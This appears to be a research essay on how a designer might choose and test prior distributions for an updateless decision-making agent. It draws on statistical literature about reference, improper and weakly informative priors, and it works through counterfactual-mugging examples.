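The prior of 0.6, which maximises the expected information from one flip, also gives the best worst case. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) note in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* that maximising expected information and optimising the worst case are equivalent problems in general. Clarke and Barron showed that Jeffreys's prior becomes the least favourable one for a code's designer as data accumulate.

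This argument suits an updateless agent better than the jury comparison does, because choosing a code means choosing a policy before seeing the data. If the agent only had to compress or forecast its observations, and its designer wanted protection against the worst hypothesis, the prior with the highest expected information would be a reasonable choice.

In the counterfactual mugging, however, the losses are in dollars. A policy's loss is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the way the coin actually lands. Paying falls short by $100 on heads, and refusing falls short by $1,000 on tails. If tails has probability t, the expected shortfall is $100(1 − t) for paying and $1,000t for refusing. The smaller of the two is largest when t = 1/11. A worst-case analysis in dollars therefore gives tails a prior of 1/11, while Bernardo's rule gives 1/2. At 1/11, paying and refusing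 have equal expected shortfalls, so this prior doesn't determine which to choose.

In the conversation with Irony and Singpurwalla, Bernardo similarly suggests that, for ordinary decisions, one could choose the prior that maximises missing utility instead of missing information. If missing utility means the shortfall in dollars, the prior changes with the prize, as the threshold for paying does, so no single prior would suit an agent that expects many different offers.

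### Priors for a limited amount of data

Mattingly and colleagues object to the assumption of unlimited data, since every real experiment ends. If an experimenter will flip a coin only once, the prior with the highest expected information gives a probability of one half to a coin that always lands heads and one half to a coin that always lands tails. The flip then provides exactly one bit of information. With more flips, the prior also gives probability to biases between these extremes, and it approaches Jeffreys's prior as the number of flips grows. For a quantity between 0 and 1 that someone measures once with a standard error of 0.1, the best prior by this criterion gives probability to just five values.

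The link with coding explains why the prior consists of separate points. Under the best prior, the expected number of extra bits must be the same for every value of θ with positive weight, and no larger for any other value. With finite data, this number is a smooth function of θ that usually reaches its maximum at only a few places, so the prior can put weight only there. An exact symmetry can be an exception. For example, if the possible values lie on a circle and rotating them leaves the experiment unchanged, the best prior is uniform.

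The resulting prior very likely excludes the true value. Mattingly and colleagues defend this as a way to ignore details that the experiment can't detect. In one of their examples, an experimenter measures radiation from two isotopes with unknown decay rates. When the measurements are very noisy, the prior allows only the extremes where both isotopes decay instantly or never decay. As the noise decreases, the prior first adds cases where the two rates are equal, then cases where they differ.

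Jeffreys's general rule can mislead in such problems because it gives weight to undetectable details. Mattingly and colleagues describe a model with one parameter, v, between 0 and 1 that the experiment can measure and n others that it can barely detect. The others have more room to vary when v is large, so Jeffreys's rule gives v a density of (n + 1)vⁿ. When n is nine, the probability that v exceeds 0.9 is 65%, compared with 10% under a uniform prior. Adding such details to an updateless agent's model of the world would change how much the agent cares about visibly different branches.

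A prior with only a few points avoids this problem but is dangerous to keep. Suppose an agent has the prior for a single flip, and the coin lands heads and then tails. Both hypotheses gave that sequence a probability of zero, so an updating agent has no posterior, and an updateless agent has no reason to prefer one response over another. Mattingly and colleagues accept that a second experiment may require a new prior and that the change would not follow Bayes's rule, but an agent with a fixed prior can't make that change.

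### Using a reference prior as a set of branch weights

The aim behind reference priors still makes sense when an updateless agent learns within a branch. If it forecasts flips of an ordinary coin, as Dai's forecaster predicted balls from the urn, Jeffreys's prior has only 1% of the weight in its estimate after 99 flips, so the data override the prior as Bernardo intended.

The rule is less useful for trade-offs between branches. It assigns one half to each side of Omega's coin because an even prior maximizes the information we expect to gain from seeing the result. That is a good reason to use the prior when reporting an experiment's findings, but it is no reason to give up $100 on heads for a prize on tails, because expected information doesn't depend on what the agent gains or loses.

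Bernardo also warns against interpreting reference priors as probability distributions. He regards them as technical devices for producing posteriors, and only the posteriors describe probabilities. Even the posteriors need not match anyone's beliefs. Bernardo told Irony and Singpurwalla that he would not systematically bet on them, whereas an updateless agent has to bet on the prior itself.

More modestly, a designer could follow Bernardo's advice and use reference priors as part of a sensitivity analysis, much like Goldstein's check across reasonable priors. The designer would derive a reference prior from each of several rankings and see whether these priors all lead to the same policy. In the game with the turtles they don't, so the designer would need other grounds for deciding how much each branch matters.

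## Testing for infinite total weight

The flat prior on a normal mean and the prior 1/σ on a standard deviation are both improper, which means their total weight is infinite. Statisticians use them anyway because the posterior is often proper. Suppose a single observation x comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1. A flat prior gives every θ the same density. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives a bell curve around x with a finite area, so the posterior is normal with mean x and standard deviation 1. An updating agent acts on this posterior and never uses the prior's total weight.

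An updateless agent needs a prior with finite total weight because it ranks policies by their Bayes risk, which averages the loss over the whole prior. Under squared-error loss, reporting x as the estimate has an average loss of 1 at every θ, which adds up to infinity over the entire number line. Reporting x + 1 has an average loss of 2 at every θ, and reporting x/2 has an average loss of (1 + θ²)/4. Their totals are also infinite, so the agent can't use them to rank the three policies.

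The agent could instead add up the difference between two policies' losses. That works for x and x + 1, because reporting x is better at every θ. It fails when each policy is better over an infinite range. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if θ is positive, and pays $1,000 if θ is negative and the agent would have paid the $100 had θ been positive. Under the flat prior, the policy of paying gains an infinite amount over the negative values of θ and loses an infinite amount over the positive ones.

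If the designer cuts the prior off at −n and n, negative and positive values each have a probability of 1/2, and paying is worth $450. If the designer cuts it off at −n and 20n, negative values have a probability of 1/21, and paying is worth about −$48. As n grows, both ranges expand to cover the whole line, and for any particular x, both posteriors approach the same normal distribution. An updating agent would therefore treat the two cut-offs alike, but an updateless agent pays under the first and refuses under the second.

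### Stein's result

When a prior is proper and the Bayes risk is finite, no other policy can have a lower loss than the best policy in every state, because its average loss would then be lower too. This guarantee doesn't hold when the prior's total weight is infinite. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that a policy based on a flat prior can have a higher loss than another policy in every state.

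James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, give an explicit rival. Suppose a scientist measures p unrelated quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and the loss is the total squared error. With a flat prior, the scientist reports the measurements unchanged, for an average loss of p. The James–Stein estimate multiplies every measurement by

1 − (p − 2)/S

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. Its average loss is

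p − (p − 2)² E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)]

where K is a random count from a Poisson distribution whose mean is half the sum of the squared true values. When p is at least three, the term after the minus sign is positive whatever the true values are. The table gives the average loss for ten quantities.

| Sum of squared true values | Measurements unchanged | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.2 |
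| 100 | 10 | 9.4 |

The improvement is in the total error, and the error for an individual quantity can increase. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth equal to 4. The James–Stein estimate reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. James and Stein showed that a similar improvement is possible for some losses that level off, although some statisticians had suspected that the result depended on an unbounded loss.

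A proper prior makes the comparison straightforward. If each true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A, reporting ten measurements unchanged has a Bayes risk of 10. The best policy has a Bayes risk of 10A/(A + 1), which is 5 when A is 1 and 9.9 when A is 100. The James–Stein estimate does slightly worse than the best policy, with risks of 6 and 9.92.

An improper prior doesn't always lead to a policy that loses everywhere. With one or two quantities, no rival beats the unchanged measurements everywhere. *A new perspective on dominating the James-Stein estimator* (2025) notes that the James–Stein estimate loses everywhere to other estimates, including one from an improper prior that favours values near zero.

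A proper prior doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, discuss an old example with a single observation x and a prior proportional to e^(aθ). When a is 1, the statistician reports x + 1, which at every θ has twice the average loss of reporting x. They then replace this prior with a proper one, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and multiply the squared error by e^(θ²/2). The loss now grows as fast as the prior shrinks, so their product has the same form as before. The statistician therefore still reports x + 1, and the Bayes risk is still infinite.

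### The marginalisation paradox

In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek published a collection of problems in which two analysts start from the same improper prior and reach incompatible posteriors. One of the simplest, from an earlier paper by Stone and Dawid, concerns the exponential waiting times until two machines break down. Machine 1 breaks down at rate θφ and machine 2 at rate φ. The prior gives θ = 1 and θ = 4 probability one half each and is flat on φ.

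One analyst sees both machines' times to failure, 10 days for machine 1 and 20 days for machine 2. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) shows that after averaging over φ, this analyst's posterior for θ is proportional to

π(θ) θ/(θ + z)³

where z is the ratio of the second time to the first, here 2. The formula doesn't contain the times themselves, so it seems that the analyst could have discarded everything except the ratio.

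Another analyst sees only the ratio. Its distribution depends on θ but not on φ, so this analyst doesn't need a prior for φ. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) gives the resulting posterior, which is proportional to

π(θ) θ/(θ + z)²

With z = 2, the analyst who sees both times gives θ = 1 a probability of 2/3, and the analyst who sees only the ratio gives it 1/2. Suppose an updateless agent considers a policy of paying 60 cents, whenever the ratio is very close to 2, for a ticket that pays $1 if θ = 1. On average, the policy makes money under the first probability and loses money under the second, although it uses only the ratio.

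Kass and Wasserman reproduce a proof that this conflict can't happen with a proper prior. The proof requires the total weight to be finite because it averages over the data that the second analyst doesn't see. With the flat prior on φ, every range of ratios has infinite weight, so conditioning on the ratio alone means dividing infinity by infinity. In this example, a prior proportional to 1/φ makes the analysts agree, even though it is also improper, but a designer would have to notice the conflict before looking for such a prior.

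### Bets that lose whatever the truth

Another of Stone's examples uses a four-sided die with faces marked a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone tosses it many times and writes down the results, deleting a symbol and its inverse whenever they are next to each other. The remaining string is θ. One more toss, followed by a deletion if necessary, turns θ into x. A statistician sees x and has to infer whether the last toss caused a deletion.

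For any nonempty string θ, exactly one of the four faces causes a deletion, so the probability of a deletion is 1/4. But a given x could have come from four strings. Three are one symbol longer than x, in which case the last toss caused a deletion, and the fourth is one symbol shorter. Under a flat prior on strings, all four are equally likely, so the posterior probability of a deletion is 3/4 whatever x is. Stone called this conflict a strong inconsistency.

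The conflict exposes the statistician to bad bets. Suppose that after every x, someone offers a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the last toss caused a deletion. According to the posterior, each ticket has an expected profit of 15 cents, but whatever θ is, buying it loses 35 cents on average. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, explain that strong inconsistency is generally equivalent to a Dutch book, a system of bets that makes money for the other side whatever the truth. They construct one against a prior that statisticians often recommend for covariance matrices, so the problem extends beyond artificial examples.

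An updateless agent gets two contradictory values for the policy of buying every ticket. If it first adds up the results for each θ, every string contributes a loss of 35 cents and the total is minus infinity. If it first adds up the results for each x, every observation contributes a profit of 15 cents and the total is plus infinity. The proof that an ordinary statistician can wait for the data reverses the order of these two sums, which changes the answer here because the gains and losses are both infinite.

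### What a cut-off repairs

The obvious remedy is to truncate the prior. If the designer allows only strings of up to 100 symbols and gives them equal probability, the contradiction disappears. An x of 100 or 101 symbols can now have come only from a shorter string, so the last toss didn't cause a deletion. Kass and Wasserman report that the probability of seeing such an x approaches 2/3 as the cut-off grows. In the remaining third of cases, the posterior probability of a deletion is still 3/4, so the overall probability is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, as it should be.

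The agent's best policy is now to buy the ticket whenever x has fewer than 100 symbols. This has an expected profit of 5 cents, but the profit depends entirely on strings near the cut-off. Each extra symbol roughly triples the number of strings, so 8/9 of the prior's weight is on strings of 99 or 100 symbols. The policy earns an average of 10 cents on those strings and loses 35 cents on almost all the others. If the true string has 50 symbols, the agent still buys every ticket at a loss. Raising the limit to 1,000 symbols would only extend the range of lengths where the agent loses money.

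Other ways of making the prior proper don't avoid this problem. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that if an improper prior is strongly inconsistent, no proper prior can approximate its posteriors well on average. They measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under each. In the die game, the posteriors from any proper prior are on average at least 1/2 away from the flat prior's posteriors.

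This theorem averages over the data that the proper prior predicts, and that choice matters in a long dispute about the marginalisation paradox. Jaynes argued that the two analysts had used different prior information, and that only a careful limit of proper priors would give the right answer. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, points out that Dawid, Stone and Zidek also wanted a limit of proper priors. Jaynes required the posteriors to converge for each fixed observation, whereas Stone required them to be close on average over the data that each proper prior predicts.

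The improper prior e^θ, which gives a posterior mean of x + 1, illustrates the difference. One proper approximation to it is a normal distribution with mean 100 and variance 100. If x is 0, the approximation gives a posterior mean of 0.99, close to the improper prior's 1. But an agent with this proper prior expects x to be near 100, and if x is 100, its posterior mean is 100 rather than 101. As the prior's mean and variance increase together, x + 1 becomes accurate for any fixed x but remains wrong where the agent expects x to fall.

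Stone's requirement seems to suit an updateless agent better, since a policy's value is also an average over the observations the prior predicts. Wallstrom shows that limits of this kind avoid the marginalisation paradox. They exist for simple problems with an unknown location or scale, but apparently not for most of the problems that led to inconsistencies, so Wallstrom still considers the paradox a serious challenge to objective priors.

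The full definition of a reference prior contains a similar requirement, and Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that it rules out strong inconsistency. A prior meets this requirement if at least one sequence of cut-offs works. For a normal mean with prior 1 + e^θ, cutting off at −e^(2n) and n works, but −n and n does not. A designer who knows that a suitable sequence exists still has to find it, and an improper prior that meets the requirement still gives many policies an infinite Bayes risk.

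### The Lindley–Bartlett effect

Truncation can also create a problem that is easy to miss. Suppose a scientist tests whether a normal mean is exactly zero, and gives this null hypothesis a probability of one half. If the mean isn't zero, its prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s. The scientist takes 100 observations, each with variance 1, and they average 0.25. The standard error is 0.1, so the average is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which most scientists would count as evidence against the null.

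The Bayes factor for the null is the probability density of the data under the null divided by their density under the alternative. For n observations with an average z standard errors from zero, it is

B = √(1 + ns²) × exp[−(z²/2) × ns²/(1 + ns²)]

| Prior spread s | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 44 | 0.98 |
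| 1,000 | 439 | 0.998 |

The data are the same in every row. A wider prior spreads the alternative's weight over large means that would almost never produce an average of 0.25, so the alternative predicts the actual data worse. As *The Bayesian Way* notes, the Bayes factor in favour of the null grows without limit as the spread increases, whatever the data. If the scientist had already ruled out zero and only wanted to estimate the mean, the spread would hardly matter. The estimate would be 0.248 when s is 1 and 0.250 when s is 100.

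Lindley (1957) described the effect in terms of sample size. For any fixed significance level, a large enough sample can produce a result that is significant by the usual test even though the null has a high posterior probability. M. S. Bartlett corrected Lindley's formula in the same year, which showed the role of the prior's width. The two effects are mathematically the same because n and s appear in the formula only as ns². One million observations with a spread of 1 give the same Bayes factor as 100 observations with a spread of 100, if z is 2.5 in both cases. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) gives this as a further reason to ban improper priors from tests of point hypotheses.

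An updateless agent's prior has to cover many hypotheses of this kind, some with more adjustable quantities than others. Making each quantity's prior as wide as possible favours the hypotheses with fewer quantities, even though it may look cautious.

### Impropriety as a symptom

Kass and Wasserman argue that when an improper prior leads to a badly behaved posterior, the cause is usually the difficulty of the problem itself, not the prior's infinite total weight. They expect a very wide proper prior to behave badly on the same problem.

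One of their examples is a common model for comparing groups. Each group has its own true mean, and these means vary with an unknown standard deviation τ. A prior proportional to 1/τ gives an improper posterior, though it seems a natural choice. This prior puts infinite weight on values of τ near zero, and the data can't rule out those values because groups that differ very slightly look much like groups that don't differ at all. A wide normal prior on log τ makes the posterior proper. But if the data contain little information about τ, the resulting interval depends heavily on the prior width the scientist chooses.

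This effect can be large. Suppose, for simplicity, that the data rule out values of τ above 1 but can't distinguish between smaller ones. If the prior is uniform on log τ and the lowest allowed value is 10⁻⁴, the posterior median is 0.01. If the lowest allowed value is 10⁻²⁰, the median is 10⁻¹⁰. Both priors are proper, and the data don't favour either.

Kass and Wasserman worry much less when there is plenty of data. If the likelihood has a sharp peak away from zero, any reasonable cut-off gives nearly the same interval, and they are willing to treat even an improper posterior as a technicality. Their argument doesn't apply to an updateless agent's trade-offs between branches.

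### Checks to run

A designer can begin by adding up the prior's total weight, checking the extremes with particular care. Jeffreys's prior for a single coin flip grows without limit near 0 and 1, but its total is π, so dividing by π makes it a probability distribution. The prior 1/σ has infinite total weight, because every doubling of σ adds the same weight, about 0.69, and σ can double or halve without end.

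The designer should then check that every policy under consideration has a finite expected utility. A proper prior guarantees this if utility has both an upper and a lower limit, but not otherwise. Jeffreys chose a Cauchy prior for testing whether a normal mean θ is zero, which Kass and Wasserman attribute partly to the distribution having no finite moments. If an agent with this prior considers a bet that pays θ dollars, losing money when θ is negative, the expected gains and losses are both infinite, so the bet's expected value is undefined. The check has to include unattractive policies, since one policy with an infinite expected utility would outrank every policy with a finite one.

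Finally, the designer should move the cut-off and see whether the best policy changes. Suppose Omega pays $1,000 if a quantity lies between −1 and 1, provided the agent would have paid $100 otherwise. Under a normal prior centred on zero, the policy of paying is worth about $651 if the standard deviation is 1 and about −$91 if it is 100. The decision changes at a standard deviation of about 8.8, and a statistician might consider a prior that wide harmlessly vague.

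The designer needs a proper prior before running this last check. Kass and Wasserman found that one standard method of sensitivity analysis, which mixes a small amount of any other prior into the original, gives infinite bounds when the original is flat. Methods that give finite bounds consider too narrow a range of alternatives.

If the policy does change, the cut-off needs its own justification. *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, a reply to critics of the marginalisation paradox, suggests one for laboratory measurements. Anyone who knows the instrument could specify a lower limit for its scale, which would be enough to make the prior proper in the example with two waiting times. The designer of a general-purpose agent would need similar knowledge about every unbounded quantity in the agent's model of the world.

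## Testing vague priors when there are many unknowns

A prior can pass the checks for infinite weight and still assign probabilities near 0 or 1 to claims its designer never considered. This often happens when a designer makes the prior vague for each unknown separately and treats the unknowns as independent.

Suppose an agent's model has 1,000 unknown quantities, each with an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1,000. Any one of them could easily be 5 or 50. But the average of their squares has a prior mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of only about 45, because independent variations mostly cancel out. The square of a single quantity has a 52% probability of being below 500, while the probability that the average of all 1,000 squares is below 500 is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

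### Stein's example with many means

Data correct most, but not all, of this error. Charles Stein analysed the problem in *An Example of Wide Discrepancy Between Fiducial and Confidence Intervals* (1959). Suppose someone measures each of the 1,000 quantities once, with a standard error of 1, and the true squares average 1. The noise adds 1 to the average square, so the squared measurements average about 2. With a flat prior, the posterior for each quantity is a normal distribution around its measurement with variance 1. The posterior mean of each square is the squared measurement plus 1, so these posterior means average about 3.

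An unbiased estimate would subtract 1 from the average squared measurement to remove the noise, but the posterior mean adds 1, so it overshoots the true value by about 2 however many quantities there are. Meanwhile, the posterior narrows as the number of quantities grows. With 1,000 quantities, its standard deviation is about 0.1, which puts the true value about 20 standard deviations from the posterior mean. Kass and Wasserman report Stein's proof that, with enough quantities, one-sided intervals with a fixed posterior probability, such as 95%, almost never contain the true value, unless the quantities' true values also grow quickly as more quantities are added.

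Berger and colleagues note that very wide proper priors do no better. With a variance of 1,000, the posterior mean is 2.995, compared with 3 under the flat prior. The estimate of each quantity is reasonable and the flat prior isn't strongly inconsistent, so the test from the die game would not detect the problem. Changing the prior to improve the estimate of the average square may worsen the estimate of some other function of the unknowns, such as the largest one. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, warn that a good prior for a whole set of parameters may work badly for a function of them.

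An updating agent might tolerate an estimate of 3, since the data have brought it down from 1,000. An updateless agent with the proper prior still gives less than one part in 10⁴⁰ of the total weight to all the branches where the average square is below 500, including the one it is in. It would sacrifice almost anything in those branches for a small gain in the others.

*Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy* (Berger, 2025) describes related failures. In one, a scientist takes two measurements of each of many quantities, all with the same unknown standard deviation σ. Jeffreys's general rule gives a prior that leads to a posterior converging on half the true variance. With 1,000 quantities, this prior is proportional to 1/σ¹⁰⁰², so halving σ multiplies the prior density by more than 10³⁰¹. Berger also criticises the inverse-Wishart distribution, a common prior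 for the covariances of several variables. Its density falls to zero when the data would vary equally in two of their main directions, so it pushes those variances apart, although few people would have a reason to expect them to be far apart.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the chance of an event, such as a patient's recovery, from several predictors. The log odds of the event are

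log[θ/(1 − θ)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p

where θ is the chance and each x is a predictor, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Log odds of 4.6 correspond to a chance of 99%, so coefficients don't have to be very large to produce near-certainty.

Suppose each coefficient has an independent normal prior with mean 0. For a patient who is one standard deviation from average on each of ten predictors, the variance of the log odds is 11 times that of a single coefficient. The table shows the prior probability that the patient's chance of recovery is below 1% or above 99%.

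| Standard deviation of each coefficient | No predictors | Ten predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 58% |
| 1 | under 0.001% | 17% |
| 0.55 | under 0.001% | 1% |

Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, derive the value in the last row of the table. A uniform prior on θ corresponds to log odds with variance π²/3. Dividing this among the intercept and p coefficients gives each a variance of π²/[3(p + 1)], so the prior should narrow as the designer adds predictors, which a fixed default doesn't do. In an online discussion, *How to scale your priors by number of predictors in logistic regression*, one of the statisticians who had recommended wide Cauchy priors now leans towards a standard deviation of 1, and warns that weak priors do more damage as the number of coefficients grows. Even a standard deviation of 1 puts 17% of the probability at the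 extremes in the table.

The 2025 formula matches the variance for typical patients. For a patient three standard deviations from average on all ten predictors, the same prior puts a 38% probability on the patient's chance of the outcome being below 1% or above 99%. A designer who cares about unusual cases has to check them separately.

### Variances in hierarchical models

Many models contain groups whose effects differ by an unknown amount. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) examines data on test coaching in eight schools. The coaching effects vary between schools with standard deviation σ. Test scores range from 200 to 800, and Gelman considers 100 points a realistic upper limit for σ.

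A popular default was an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior on σ², with density proportional to

(σ²)^(−ε−1) e^(−ε/σ²)

and ε set to a small number such as 0.001. Statisticians liked it because it made computation convenient and looked vague. As ε approaches zero, however, the prior approaches 1/σ², which is uniform on log σ. A prior of this kind gave an improper posterior in Kass and Wasserman's model for comparing groups, so the result here depends heavily on ε.

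With a uniform prior on σ, Gelman found the data supported a range of values up to about 20 points, with a small tail above that. With ε = 1, the posterior closely followed the prior, which was concentrated between 0.5 and 5. With ε = 0.001, the posterior had an even sharper peak near zero. Someone using either of the ε priors would conclude the schools were more alike than the data warranted.

The prior looks even stranger when an updateless agent uses it. With ε = 0.001, it gives a probability of about 98% that σ exceeds 100 points, and 63% that σ exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ points. When an updating agent sees ordinary test results, the likelihood removes these values, so a statistician who looks only at posteriors may never notice them. An updateless agent would keep giving them most of the weight.

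Gelman recommended a uniform prior on σ when there are at least about five groups. With data from only three of the schools, this prior left an unrealistic tail of large values. A half-Cauchy prior (the positive half of a Cauchy distribution) with a scale of 25 points removed much of that tail. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) qualifies the case against the inverse-gamma prior. In most of its simulations, half-t priors, a family that includes the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of σ, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often.

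Gelman later changed his preference. His 2018 post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favours the positive half of a standard normal distribution, which has much thinner tails. The tails matter more as the number of parameters grows. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 gives a standard deviation about a 1.3% chance of exceeding 50. With 50 independent standard deviations under this prior, the chance that at least one exceeds 50 is 47%.

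### Priors that never converge on the truth

When observations fall into a finite number of categories, any prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of possible frequencies eventually leads to the true frequencies. David Freedman showed in 1963 that this can fail with infinitely many categories. He constructed a prior that gave positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but whose posterior converged on a different distribution.

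Persi Diaconis and Freedman published a more realistic example in 1986. A scientist repeatedly measures a quantity, knowing only that the distribution of the errors is symmetric around zero. The prior on that distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet process, a standard prior for unknown distributions, centred on a Cauchy curve. The Dirichlet process generates only discrete distributions, which would make exact repeats common. If the real errors vary continuously and never repeat, the posterior for the quantity behaves much as if the errors came from the Cauchy curve.

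Suppose the true quantity is 0 and the errors fall very close to −3 or 3, equally often. For a possible value t, the average Cauchy log-likelihood is highest when

[1 + (3 − t)²][1 + (3 + t)²]

is smallest, which happens at t = ±√8, or about ±2.83. The posterior therefore concentrates near 2.83 or −2.83, and sometimes jumps from one to the other as more data arrive. It never settles at 0.

An agent can't discover such a failure by consulting its prior. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, a prior gives probability 1 to the posterior converging on the truth. The exceptions therefore have prior probability zero, and an updateless agent assigns no value to guarding against them. One safeguard, due to Lorraine Schwartz, requires the prior to give positive weight to every set of distributions within a small Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth. The Dirichlet process fails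 this condition for continuous data. Designers can often meet it by smoothing the distributions it generates, but they must do this before the agent starts.

### Building and checking a less vague prior

Gelman calls a prior weakly informative if it is proper but deliberately contains less information than people have. To construct one, a designer puts each quantity on a meaningful scale, estimates the largest plausible effect, and chooses a prior that makes much larger effects unlikely without excluding them.

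*The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) uses a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters to show how a uniform prior can mislead. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more girls than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a uniform prior, the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable, and known differences between groups are usually half a point or less. A normal prior with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the estimated difference from 8 points to 0.2.

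Penalised-complexity priors make this kind of judgement more systematic. *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014) treats each part of a model as an extension of a simpler base model. For the schools, the base model is that coaching has the same effect everywhere, so σ is zero. The designer measures distance from the base model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and makes the prior density fall exponentially with that distance. Here the distance is proportional to σ, so the prior on σ is also exponential. The designer sets its rate by choosing a tail probability. For example, a 1% probability that σ exceeds 100 points gives a rate of log(100)/100, or about 0.046 per point, and a prior median of about 15 points.

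Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, object that notions such as "base model" and "model component" are conceptual rather than mathematical, and doubt that the method extends beyond specific models. The distance is also a choice, and *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023) proposes a class of priors based on a different one. For a general-purpose agent, calling one world the simple version of another may be as contentious as choosing the prior directly.

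Whichever method a designer uses, a prior predictive check can reveal unintended consequences:

1. Draw a value for every parameter from the joint prior.
2. Simulate the data that those values would produce.
3. Repeat this many times, and ask whether the simulated data are credible.
4. If they aren't, find the part of the prior responsible, change it and repeat the check.

For the schools, almost every draw from the inverse-gamma prior with ε = 0.001 would produce differences too large for the test's scale. In a blog post, *Your model gives you a lot of information about what your prior shouldn't be* (2018), a researcher's prior for a logistic model gave a probability of about one third that a group of coefficients had a standard deviation above 100. According to the post, this might be acceptable in a linear regression but makes no sense on the scale of log odds. Drawing all the parameters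 together is essential because, as the earlier table shows, a standard deviation of 1 looks harmless when there are no predictors but not when there are ten.

### Judging the prior together with the likelihood

Gelman and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a prior without knowing the likelihood it will be used with. A uniform prior on a difference between groups might be fine if the real difference is 5 percentage points, but misleading if it is 0.1 points. How much the choice of prior matters also depends on the data. After 40 successes in 75 trials, the uniform and Jeffreys priors lead to nearly the same forecast. After 75 successes in 75 trials, they differ by a factor of about two on the probability of the outcome not yet seen, much as they did after ten failures in ten trials.

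In some models, the prior influences the conclusions even with unlimited data. For example, a scientist who takes more and more readings from a random curve over a fixed interval may never distinguish a curve with high variance and long-range correlations from one with low variance and short-range correlations. The choice between these explanations then depends on the prior, so the designer needs to know which combinations of parameters the likelihood leaves uncertain.

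One objection is that this tuning adds information to the prior without acknowledging it. A prior should describe what someone knows before the experiment, yet the designer keeps adjusting it until the model behaves well. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge the tension, but point out that Jeffreys and reference priors already depend on the likelihood. They prefer to include knowledge of the subject openly. A check that uses only what the designer knew before the experiment is compatible with ordinary Bayesian reasoning, since it helps the designer express that knowledge more accurately.

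Gelman (2006) calls weakly informative priors "inherently provisional" and recommends changing them if the posterior doesn't make sense. A statistician can rerun the analysis with a new prior, but an agent with a fixed prior can't.

The objection is more serious for an updateless agent, even if its designer finishes tuning before the agent starts. The designer judges whether simulated worlds look credible by comparing them with what they know about the actual world. If they know that Omega's coin landed heads, simulated worlds with tails look wrong, and removing those worlds makes the agent refuse to pay Omega. The designer therefore has to decide which facts to leave open before using credibility as a test.

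### Checking policies instead of data

Designers could apply the same idea to an updateless agent's policies. They would choose situations that people understand well, work out which policy the agent would choose in each given its prior, and look for absurd choices. None of the statisticians above proposes this test for updateless agents, but it follows from their advice to judge priors by their consequences.

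Suppose the agent advises on a drug and uses the logistic model with ten predictors and a standard deviation of 10 for each coefficient. Under this prior, the chance of recovery is almost certain to be near 0 or 1, so if one patient recovers, the probability that another with the same characteristics will recover is about 98%. If each recovery counts as +1 and each failure as -20, the best policy is to treat all similar patients after a single success, which most doctors would consider reckless. Under the 2025 prior, the probability is only about 68%, and the agent wouldn't do this.

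The designers should also test trade-offs between branches. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $100 if the schools' σ is at most 100 points, and pays it $200 if σ is larger and the agent would have paid had σ been at most 100. Under the inverse-gamma prior with ε = 0.001, the policy of paying is worth about $195. The agent would therefore pay even after seeing ordinary schools, because of what the policy gains in worlds where coaching effects vary by more than the test can measure. Under the penalised-complexity prior, the policy is worth about −$97, so the agent refuses.

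Tests that cover only learning within a branch can miss such differences. As in the Lindley–Bartlett effect, widening a prior can leave an estimate almost unchanged but greatly reduce the prior probability of the observed data. Gelman and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on this probability must be willing to "defend every detail of your prior". An updateless agent relies on this probability whenever it weighs one branch against another.

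Builders also can't inspect every branch. If they simulate 10,000 worlds, there is a 99% chance that none will come from a set of branches with a total probability of one in a million. Yet a large enough reward in those branches can determine which policy the agent chooses, as in Demski's Lizard World. More simulations would help only if the builders could recognise the dangerous policy when they saw it, and some policies depend on predictors or rewards that nobody has thought to include in a test.

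The builders' sense of what is credible may also be too narrow. According to Berger's 2025 talk, statisticians commonly believe that people who estimate a quantity understate their likely error by at least a factor of three. In two studies of variable stars, astronomers had assessed their errors very carefully, yet the actual variances were about two and four times the stated ones. Builders who are similarly overconfident could reject branches that deserve some weight, and an updateless agent could not restore them later.

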